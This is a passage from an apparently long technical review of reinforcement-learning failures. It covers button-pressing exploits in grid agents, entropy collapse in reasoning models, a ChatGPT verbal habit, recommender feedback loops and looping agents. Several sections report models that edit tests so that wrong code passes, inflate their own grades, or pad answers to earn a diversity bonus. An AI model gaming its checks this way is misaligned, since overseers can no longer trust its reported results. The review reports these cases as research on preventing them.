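A penalty of 0.1 was enough for every run to succeed, but the agents learned more slowly than they did without the button. The success rate averaged over all of training was 60 per cent with a penalty of 0.1, 82 per cent with a penalty of 1 and 90 per cent without the button. With the 0.1 penalty, 7 of the 20 agents still pressed the button at least once per episode.

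In the simplified grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114, which lies between the penalty that failed and the one that worked. Another possible threshold in that range is about 0.05, where random pressing would break even. An agent that presses at random makes the equivalent of about 14 presses per episode after discounting. At 0.01 per press, the total penalty is 0.14, which leaves most of the reward from the needs, while at 0.1 it is 1.4, about twice what the needs can provide. Training at 0.03 could help show which threshold matters, although Metoyer notes that the optimal policy's threshold may be higher in the full task.

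Penalizing an exploit has also worked with language models. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. A model received a reward of 1 if its program passed a test, but it could edit the test or the puzzle so that a wrong answer passed. Cheating therefore earned as much as solving the puzzle, whereas Metoyer's agents would have earned more by solving the task.

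One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was first trained on example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on about 96 per cent of puzzles. Khalifa and colleagues then subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for passing by cheating. Each penalty reduced cheating to below 20 per cent, and correct solutions kept increasing. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned 0.25 while failing honestly earned nothing, but solving the puzzle was now clearly better than cheating. A strict instruction not to modify the test also suppressed cheating, but the share of correct solutions fell to zero. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best, and the model then solved about 78 per cent of puzzles correctly.

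A designer can penalise an exploit only if they can detect each use. In the number puzzles, comparing the files before and after was enough to do this. In Osei's cleaning grid, the reward from the dirt sensor equals the amount of dirt delivered plus the number of penalised acts, such as covering dirt. A strict limit of K such acts would therefore guarantee that the amount of dirt delivered was at least the sensor reward minus K. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under such a limit.

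Other kinds of tampering are harder to count. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) let two models' grades of their own work determine their reward. The models gave themselves much higher grades without becoming correspondingly more accurate, particularly when they summarised texts. A designer could not simply penalise high grades, because some of them would be deserved.

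### How much the needs helped exploration

Without the button, the need-based reward helped agents learn DoorKey. With normalisation on, all 20 runs solved it at g = 1/160, compared with 11 of 20 on the task reward alone. The improvement seems to have come from rewarding the agent for the key and the door. Letting the needs grow back gave no consistent advantage. Agents first solved the task after about 283,000 steps when needs never grew back, about 312,000 at g = 1/160, and about 222,000 at g = 1/640.

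Metoyer also tested the need for new views on its own against a novelty bonus of 0.001/√n for the nth time the agent saw a view in the current episode. Metoyer scaled the need-based reward so that a random agent would earn the same from either. Agents succeeded in 17 of 20 runs with the novelty bonus, compared with 11 of 20 with the need for new views at g = 1/640 and none at g = 1/160. In tests on larger, 16-by-16 layouts during training, the novelty agents averaged a success rate of 58 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the need-based agents at g = 1/640 and 1 per cent at g = 1/160.

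A follow-up gives further evidence that the designer's choice of events mattered. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used automatic search to design need-based rewards from four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and operating a door or opening a box. An evolutionary method and random sampling each tried 120 combinations of weights, relief and growth rates. Metoyer then tested the best reward from each method on a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used.

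On that task, the agent succeeded in all 20 runs with the original reward, which it received for new views, picking up the key and opening the locked door. It succeeded in 4 of 20 runs with the reward from the evolutionary search, and in none with the other searched reward, the novelty bonus or the task reward alone. But on another task, where the agent also received the original reward for any pick-up or door, it succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs with that reward, compared with 8 of 20 with the evolutionary search's reward.

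### Why the learner may have failed

Metoyer offers an explanation for the failures with the button but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses often enough to keep its needs low, so it collects most of the available reward before it has learned anything. After that, the need-based reward mainly teaches it when to press. Agents pressed more early in training. After 200,000 steps with normalisation on, they spent 25 per cent of steps pressing at g = 1/160 and 71 per cent at g = 1/40. By the end of training, these shares had fallen to 6 and 27 per cent. The reward for reaching the goal was rare by comparison. Normalisation puts all the advantages in a batch on one scale, so with such frequent rewards for pressing, the goal reward may have had little effect on what the agent learned.

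Normalisation cannot be the whole cause, because with it off, all 40 DoorKey runs without the button succeeded and all 40 with the button failed. The button may also have removed the guidance that the other agents received, as well as adding a distraction. Without the button, the agent receives a reward of at least 0.25 when it first picks up the key. If it has pressed the button seven steps earlier, with g = 1/160, the need has grown to only 0.04 and the reward for the key is about 0.002. The same applies to the door. Lost guidance could explain the failures with normalisation off, where the task reward alone was never enough. With normalisation on, agents with the button did worse than agents with no need-based reward at all, so something else must also have hurt them.

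The follow-up fits this account, though Metoyer did not design it as a test of lost guidance. In the reward from the evolutionary search, only the need for new views grew back, so one press removed all further reward for picking up the key or opening the door in that episode. With this reward, 20 of 20 runs solved DoorKey without the button and 4 of 20 with it. In a separate set of runs, 8 of 20 solved it on the task reward alone. The reward from the search was also capped at 0.64, and agents with the button collected an average of 0.637 from it. Since the button was absent during the search, the search could not reject rewards vulnerable to it. Metoyer recommends including any exploits designers can foresee.

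PPO can fail in a similar way even with an exact potential-based reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to pass through a gap in a wall and reach a goal, using the length of the shortest route as the potential. When the agents saw only a 5-by-5 block of squares, 3 of 10 runs with shaping never learned and went round in loops until time ran out, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out earned a total reward of about 2.5 to 2.8 before discounting, compared with 2.1 for those that reached the goal, although the discounted return was still higher for reaching the goal.

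Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that this extra reward for lingering caused the loops, so they raised the potential by 1 everywhere except at the end, which turned the reward into a small penalty. Two of 10 runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown. On a similar task with lava in place of the wall, the same kind of shaping helped agents learn faster. But when they rewarded progress towards the goal without penalising retreat, as in the first bicycle experiments, none of 20 runs learned.

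### Dropping the key and picking it up again

Metoyer also studied a loop that does not involve the button. The agent can relieve its need to pick things up by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again. As in the earlier example of eating and getting hungry again, a full cycle yields no net reward. With discounting, the agent loses slightly, because the growing need reduces its reward before the next pick-up restores it. Even so, many agents in DoorKey learned to repeat the cycle when their needs grew quickly. The table shows runs without the button and with normalisation on that ended training with the task unsolved and more than five of these repeats per episode.

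| Growth of each need per step | Runs that kept repeating |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two experiments |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

When needs grew at the fastest rate, these agents kept the need to pick things up low while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. They lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode from the need-based reward. The best solutions that Metoyer checked returned at least 0.97 on every layout, so the agents were stuck in a learning trap. Those solutions usually included one extra drop and pick-up on the way, which was worthwhile at this rate, but it was not worthwhile to keep repeating the cycle without solving the task.

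The habit also depended on normalisation. With g = 1/40 and three sizes of need-based reward, 27 of 60 runs repeated the cycle with normalisation on, and none of 60 did with it off. In a later experiment, the counts were 9 of 20 with it on and 0 of 20 with it off. But when Metoyer gave a fixed, uncapped bonus for each event, all 20 runs repeated the cycle even without normalisation. These agents picked up the key about 297 times per episode and collected about 77 in bonuses, compared with a task reward of at most 1. The fault in that case was in the reward, because a learner that found the goal would have received less by going there.

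In KeyCorridor, the repetition was temporary. At the three growth rates from 1/160 to 1/20, the typical run peaked early in training at 8, 12 and 28 pick-ups per episode, respectively. By the end, every run had solved the task and the typical agent picked up the key only once or twice per episode.

Finding the goal earlier was not enough to prevent the habit in DoorKey. Metoyer started some early episodes in the room with the goal to test whether agents fall into the habit when they take too long to find it, which might explain the difference between the tasks. The cycle persisted in 10 of 20 runs with these easier starts, compared with 9 of 20 without them.

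### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. Nine failed:

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A formula based on growth rate, discount factor and reward size predicts how often agents repeat the key cycle | At γ = 0.95 it predicted at most 2 of 10 runs, but 7 did |
| Paying for each event only once per episode prevents repetition | All 10 runs crossed the threshold, though replays showed agents prolonging episodes instead of repeating the cycle |
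| The cycle takes hold before the agent finds the goal | Starting near the goal did not reduce it |
| Larger need-based rewards increase repetition, and normalisation removes the effect of size | Without normalisation, no run repeated the cycle at any size |
| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They gave no consistent advantage |
| Normalisation increases repeated pressing | Every run with the button exceeded the threshold, with or without it |
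| At a price of 0.1, agents keep pressing and fail | All 20 runs succeeded |
| Agents also repeat the key cycle in KeyCorridor | None did so at the end of training |
| At least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and later failed had partly learned the task | 7 of 77 had |

Metoyer first thought the agents in the main experiment had lost a skill, but the last result changed that explanation to one in which they never acquired it. Metoyer self-reported the times at which these predictions were recorded. Metoyer published the plan for the follow-up before the search began, and the prediction that the button would prevent learning was correct.

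The evidence comes from one learning algorithm, PPO, with almost the same settings throughout, on small grid tasks where the button was always one action away. PPO received a small bonus for policy entropy, which Metoyer considers the most important setting left untested because the agents with the button stayed so close to random. The original program also failed to detect doors opening during the first training episode in each of 16 parallel copies of the task. Most agents with the button still failed in the follow-up, which corrected this fault.

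## Reasoning models whose answers narrow during training

Metoyer's agents with the button kept acting almost at random. Language models trained to reason tend to develop the opposite problem, answering a question in nearly the same way every time. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and typically receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and often use the GRPO algorithm.

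Suppose a model can approach a type of problem in ten ways. If it uses them equally often, its policy entropy is log 10, or 2.30. If it uses one of them 99 per cent of the time and divides the rest equally among the other nine, its entropy is 0.08. There is then a 92 per cent chance that all eight answers in a sampled group use the dominant approach, so training has little chance to reward the others.

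Entropy falls partly because the model drops approaches that give wrong answers, which is the purpose of the training. But it can also drop correct ones. Lochab and colleagues showed that when two answers are both correct, the one more common at the start tends to increase its lead.

In practice, researchers measure the average entropy per token rather than the entropy over approaches. As with the entropy bonus in the boat race, this measure includes variation in wording, and even an average of 0.05 per token adds up to 50 over a 1,000-token answer.

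### Entropy and test scores

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models, which had not been through this kind of training before, on mathematics and programming. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in scores. The two were related by

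R = −a × e^H + b,

where R is the test score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and set of training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, for example, a fall in entropy from 1 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.21. The remaining fall to zero adds only 0.13, and the score can't rise above b − a, or 0.4. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted final scores with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

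Cui and colleagues describe this as trading entropy for performance. The fit alone doesn't establish that one causes the other, since both change steadily during training. When they later held entropy at different levels, they found no relationship between the level and the score. They acknowledge that other models and training data have produced different patterns. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a training method that drove entropy close to zero early on, yet a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 71.0 per cent of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best method in the comparison reached 77.2 per cent.

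Cui and colleagues also worked out what makes entropy fall. For an idealised learner, the change in entropy after an update is approximately

−η × Cov(log p, A),

where p is the probability of a choice, A is its advantage and η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive when the choices the model already favours also score above average. If a model uses method X 90 per cent of the time and method Y 10 per cent, and only X works, the covariance is about 0.2 and entropy falls. If only Y works, the covariance is about −0.2 and entropy rises. In their training runs, the covariance stayed mostly positive. A few tokens contributed far more than the rest. At the first training step of a 7-billion-parameter model, the average was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 for the top 0.02 per cent.

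Low entropy can also stop learning, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports such a case in a model first trained to imitate example solutions for 5.8 passes through the data. Between steps 50 and 200 of reinforcement learning, its accuracy fell from 8.5 to 2.0 per cent. At 2 per cent accuracy, about 85 per cent of groups of eight independent answers contain no correct one.

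### One attempt compared with 256

Researchers also measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, because a model's accuracy on a single attempt does not measure how many problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5 per cent of attempts, and training raises this to 90 per cent for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. Pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent.

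In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it with GRPO on olympiad-level mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
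|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain with one attempt is much larger than the loss with 256 attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 over many attempts and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve.

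Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. They made the trained models' answers more random until the entropy of those answers matched the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better over many attempts, so low entropy does not fully explain the gap.

### Does training remove solutions or change which come first?

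One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess some answers correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and reports a benefit from training at every number of attempts. But guessing is unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. Yue and colleagues had also checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

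Training may also have been too short or used unsuitable problems. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, but a group of eight training answers will include a correct one less than 1 per cent of the time. Training therefore rarely has a correct answer to reinforce on problems at the edge of the model's ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this argument and proposes changing the order and difficulty of the problems.

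There is some evidence that longer training produces new abilities. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 project, for the claim that prolonged training solved problems the base model had failed despite extensive sampling. Training for longer isn't always enough, though. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the model suddenly got worse at programming during one extended run. The researchers dealt with such failures by restarting the optimiser, which computes the updates, and by making the current model the new reference point for the penalty on moving too far. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that made almost no progress for a long time and then abruptly learned to solve programming tasks, although one later collapsed when training continued.

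More varied problems can help too. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined pairs of existing problems into new ones and tested the models on combinations of three. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs averaged 73.7 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for one trained on the original problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on puzzles with three or four numbers also solved puzzles with five and six. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70 per cent of the five-number puzzles within 32 attempts. The models also recovered a family of solution patterns that the researchers had removed from the training puzzles.

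These results show that models can apply what they learn to harder problems. They are weaker evidence about the limit that Yue and colleagues measured, because the *Composition-RL* figures are average accuracies and 32 attempts are far fewer than 256. Both sides could be right about different tasks. Short training on familiar competition mathematics may mostly change how likely a model is to produce solutions it could already find, while longer training on less familiar tasks may add new ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that current training mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It traces one trained model's gains on hard problems to a few decisions that its base model would not make. Those decisions could make a solution possible even if the base model could have written most of its steps.

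### When repeating a method is a fault

The racing boat could collect points from the same targets repeatedly, but a reasoning model's episode ends when it answers. The model instead repeats a method across many questions. A correct method earns the full reward each time, and no other method can earn more. Designers usually want this too, since the model doesn't need a new way to solve the same equation every time.

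The reward also measures only single attempts. In Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 kept rising as pass@256 fell, so by the reward it trained on, the model was improving and was not in a learning trap. But it lost an ability that the reward did not measure, and that loss would matter to a user who can check answers and try many times.

Narrowing more closely resembles a learning trap when accuracy stops improving while a better policy remains available. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes this in agents that research a question over many steps. Entropy dropped sharply while the reward was still below the level it would eventually reach, and the agents kept making nearly identical searches. The researchers treat a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, they return to a version of the model from before the collapse and resume training with a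 larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that repetition can also be a mistake when the reward is uncertain. If half of users want answer A and half want answer B, a model that always gives A satisfies half of them, while one that offers both can satisfy everyone.

### Looser clipping and limits on a few tokens

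PPO and GRPO limit how far a batch of answers can change the probability of a token. Normally, once the probability of a rewarded token has risen by 20 per cent, the learner gets no credit for raising it further. This restricts unusual choices more than common ones. A token with a probability of 0.01 is limited to about 0.012, but one with a probability of 0.9 is not limited at all, because a 20 per cent rise would take it to 1.08, above the maximum of 1.

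*DAPO* (2025) raises the upper limit to 28 per cent, a change called clip-higher. A token then needs at least 16 batches to rise from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old limit. The paper leaves the lower limit unchanged, because loosening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this choice. Removing the upper limit raised entropy and removing the lower one reduced it, so some of the narrowing comes from the clipping rule rather than the reward.

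Clip-higher raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 36 to 38 per cent. A later change, which replaced groups in which every answer received the same reward, raised it from 42 to 50 per cent. The developers added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

Cui and colleagues instead targeted the few tokens that drive entropy down. For each token, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above average. Their first method, Clip-Cov, randomly selects about 0.02 per cent of the batch's tokens from those with very high products and leaves them out of the update. The second, KL-Cov, still updates on the tokens with the highest products but penalises changes to their probabilities.

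Scores are percentages. The averages are unweighted means of the seven published benchmark scores, and they differ by up to 1.3 points from the averages Cui and colleagues report.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AIME 2025 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 16.2 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 22.7 | 87.0 |
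| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 84.6 |

The larger model's gains suggest that plain GRPO had left it in a learning trap, because the same model scored higher with the same reward for correct answers. An ordinary entropy bonus did not produce these gains. As in the boat race, small bonuses did little and a large one made the output too random. One intermediate setting kept entropy stable but did not improve on the other methods.

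Later comparisons are less favourable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, no method was consistently best across model sizes and measures. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8 per cent on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and almost all of them failed, which left the model little to learn from. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that clip-higher prevented entropy collapse but that progress still stalled later, and warns that too much entropy also weakens learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide that recommends Clip-Cov, reports runs in which models improved usefully while entropy was low, and advises checking test scores as well as entropy.

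### Rewards for new and different solutions

Designers can also reward variety directly, but the result depends on how they measure it. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained models to recommend a city to visit in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. With an ordinary reward, the model kept recommending the same city. With a bonus for the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, two cities dominated.

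Average distance can be higher when answers cluster at the extremes than when they are evenly spread. For example, if four answers are points on a line from 0 to 1, placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives 0.56. Chen and colleagues therefore turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and rewarded the model for the volume that these lists span together. A duplicate answer adds no volume, and the model trained with this reward recommended the widest range of cities.

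In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a larger language model to sort answers to reasoning problems by method. They divide each answer's advantage by fᵃ, where f is the number of answers in the group that use the same method and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much sharing a method shrinks the advantage. Suppose five of eight answers solve an equation correctly with the quadratic formula, one solves it by factoring, and two are wrong. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.58. With a = 1, the factoring answer keeps 0.58 and the other five get 0.12 each, so the two methods receive equal total credit. The formula also reduces the penalty for wrong answers that share a method.

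Hu and colleagues averaged pass@k over all values of k up to 256. On AIME problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.302 before training, 0.273 after GRPO and 0.335 with their method. On mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, their method also beat GRPO but only matched the untrained model, at 0.291.

Other methods measure novelty against a fixed or growing reference. *ExTra* (2026) stores earlier answers to each question and gives a bonus for correct answers that differ from them. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers whose reasoning a frozen earlier version of the model would have been unlikely to produce. If the comparison used the current model instead, the standard for novelty would shift during training. In small pilot experiments, one kind of entropy bonus did as well as this reward but was less stable, and others ended below the baseline.

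A model can also learn to exploit the diversity bonus itself. When Chen and colleagues combined their bonus with a reward for correct answers on GSM8K, the model learned to give the correct answer first and then add random text. This made its answers look different without any new reasoning, much as a random screen keeps giving a curious agent something new. The model also exploited an attempted fix based on similarity. For reasoning tasks, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the simple correctness check with a reward model, a network trained to judge the quality of the whole answer.

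*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) explains that such exploits are attractive because, on hard problems, being different is much easier than being correct. It caps the diversity reward, reduces it over time and, like *ExTra*, gives it only for correct answers. That last condition stops a model from being rewarded for varied mistakes, but it would not have stopped the random text on GSM8K, because those answers were correct.

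Preventing that exploit requires a check on the text itself. *Count Counts* (2025) gives language models a count-based novelty bonus but excludes irrelevant material, such as program code in a mathematics task where the model can't run it. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when an answer reaches a minimum quality, and penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. Hu and colleagues instruct the model that sorts the answers to ignore wording and length, so text added after a solution should not count as a new method if that model sorts correctly.

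## Rewarded habits and repeated actions in deployed systems

A rewarded habit also appeared in ChatGPT, a very widely used product. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics. It found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI gives no starting frequency, so the words may still have been rare.

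The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found it concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could choose this option, which added a prompt asking the model to be a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

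The prompt explained some of this, but the habit had also grown from one model to the next, which suggested that training contributed. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets in the audit.

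### Was the word itself rewarded?

That comparison leaves open whether the grader favored the creature words themselves or playful answers, which happened to contain more of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls the second process "trait hitchhiking". In its simulation, a small policy trained with GRPO earned reward only for the quality of its actions. Traits that were correlated with quality still became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. A trait that no action displayed could not change.

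Suppose half of a model's answers are playful, and that a goblin appears in 10 per cent of the playful answers and 2 per cent of the others. If training makes every answer playful, the share of answers with a goblin rises from 6 to 10 per cent and then stops. If the grader also gives higher scores for the word itself, the share can keep rising. OpenAI could tell which is happening by replacing the goblin with another image in otherwise identical answers and scoring them again.

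A developer might also catch such a habit before it spreads. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning from how common each one is beforehand and how strongly the reward favours it. In the simplest equation of this kind, the odds of a favoured behaviour grow by a fixed percentage with each batch. At 5 per cent per batch, a favoured word that appears in one answer in a thousand would appear in about one in nine after 100 batches. Beam's developers used their predictions to design filters and reward changes meant to reduce heavy use of templates and unnecessary formatting.

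### How the habit spread and why it lasted

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. Training seems to have made the words more likely in general, even outside the Nerdy personality.

Developers also reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. The next model then copies words that the earlier model was rewarded for using, and uses them more. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI did not report training a model without these examples, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the habit.

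OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also filtered creature words out of training data and removed the reward that favoured them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it as forbidding talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

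The models were fixated only in a narrow sense, since they still answered questions and wrote code, and the habit affected only an occasional phrase. With the Nerdy prompt, the reward was at fault. Mentioning creatures raised the score, so more exploration would not have removed the habit. Without the prompt, mentioning creatures brought no extra reward, so the habit was a side effect of training rather than an optimal loop or a learning trap. Reducing the reward for repeated mentions within an answer would have done little, since one goblin per answer is enough to make the habit obvious. The reward would have had to fall as the word became more common across answers.

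### Recommenders that change what their users like

OpenAI had to train a new model to remove the habit properly. A recommender system, which chooses videos, news or products for a user, can keep learning from clicks while it is in use, and it may also change the user's interests. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studied what happens when each recommendation shifts the user's interest in the item shown.

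They describe the interest in an item by a number μ, which can be positive or negative, and call the system degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from its starting value. In the weak form, interest keeps swinging farther out but may come back. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. In the strong form, interest moves away for good, which also requires that the size of each change be limited and that very high interest rise on average by more than some fixed amount while very low interest falls. Both results assume that the system keeps showing the item forever.

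In their simulation, a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1 / (1 + e^−μ). A click raises μ by a fixed amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. With δ = 0.01 and a starting interest of 1, the user at first clicks 73 per cent of the time, so interest rises by about 0.005 per showing on average. If interest changes by the average amount at each showing, the probability of a click reaches about 91 per cent after 200 showings and 99 per cent after 500. If interest starts at −1, it tends to fall instead. This is the reverse of diminishing returns, because each click makes the item more rewarding to show again.

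Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and state that interest in every item goes to an extreme. That is doubtful for the half of the items with a negative δ. For these items, a click lowers interest and a refusal raises it, so the average change pushes interest back towards zero, as when someone tires of a food and later wants it again. They satisfy only the weak condition, through rare runs of chance outcomes.

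The simulated systems chose five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. All but the one that chose at random soon narrowed their choices to about five items whose appeal grew with clicks. This loop is close to optimal under a reward for clicks, because five items that the user always clicks give the highest possible number of clicks. When Jiang and colleagues added a little exploration, in the form of slight noise, to a system that knew the user's interests exactly, interests moved to extremes faster because the system found items with faster-growing appeal. Larger amounts of noise slowed this shift.

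A limit on how often any one item appears would prevent the loop, but a fixed catalogue would eventually run out. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend adding new items at a steady rate and continuing to explore. New items alone were not enough, because the systems that knew the user's interests and always chose the top items still drove those interests to extremes. A system that first tried every new item stopped driving interests to extremes, even when the catalogue grew more slowly.

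Their model has a single user and treats items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) argues that this contradicts how many recommenders work, since they infer one person's tastes from those of similar people. A user's interest also can't be observed directly in practice, which makes the theory hard to test. The field studies from 2014 to 2018 that Jiang and colleagues review had mixed results. On the film site MovieLens, both the recommendations and the films people chose became less varied over time. On Facebook, people's own choices narrowed what they saw more than the algorithm did, and several studies of online news found evidence against such narrowing.

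### Agents that repeat a call and learn nothing

Deployed language-model agents often repeat themselves without receiving any reward. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent that had clicked a dead link three times clicked it again. The researchers checked that the fault lay with the agent and not with a broken environment. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted cases in which an agent called the same tool with the same arguments for three or more turns in a row. One model did so in 28.9 per cent of its samples and another in 12.4 per cent. The first model sometimes wrote that it was giving up, then wrote the same thing on the next turn.

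*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call and gets exactly the same result. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time because it never marked the server as visited.

Long tasks fill a model's context window, so agents often replace older steps with a summary. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of runs with its full history and 57.3 per cent with summaries. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 histories and deleted the record of the latest call from a copy of each. The model repeated that call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record present and 48.8 per cent with it deleted.

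Forgetting is therefore one cause, but in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. GPT-5-mini also kept moving back and forth in the boat race after noting that it was doing so.

Runs with loops fail more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 per cent of them, compared with 12 per cent of runs without loops. However, hard tasks might cause both the loops and the failures. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. It also found that moderate noise in the model's observations went with fewer loops and more success. Defazio and Graepel had suspected that random actions helped their Atari agents in the same way, by interrupting useless repetition.

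### Limits, blockers and training

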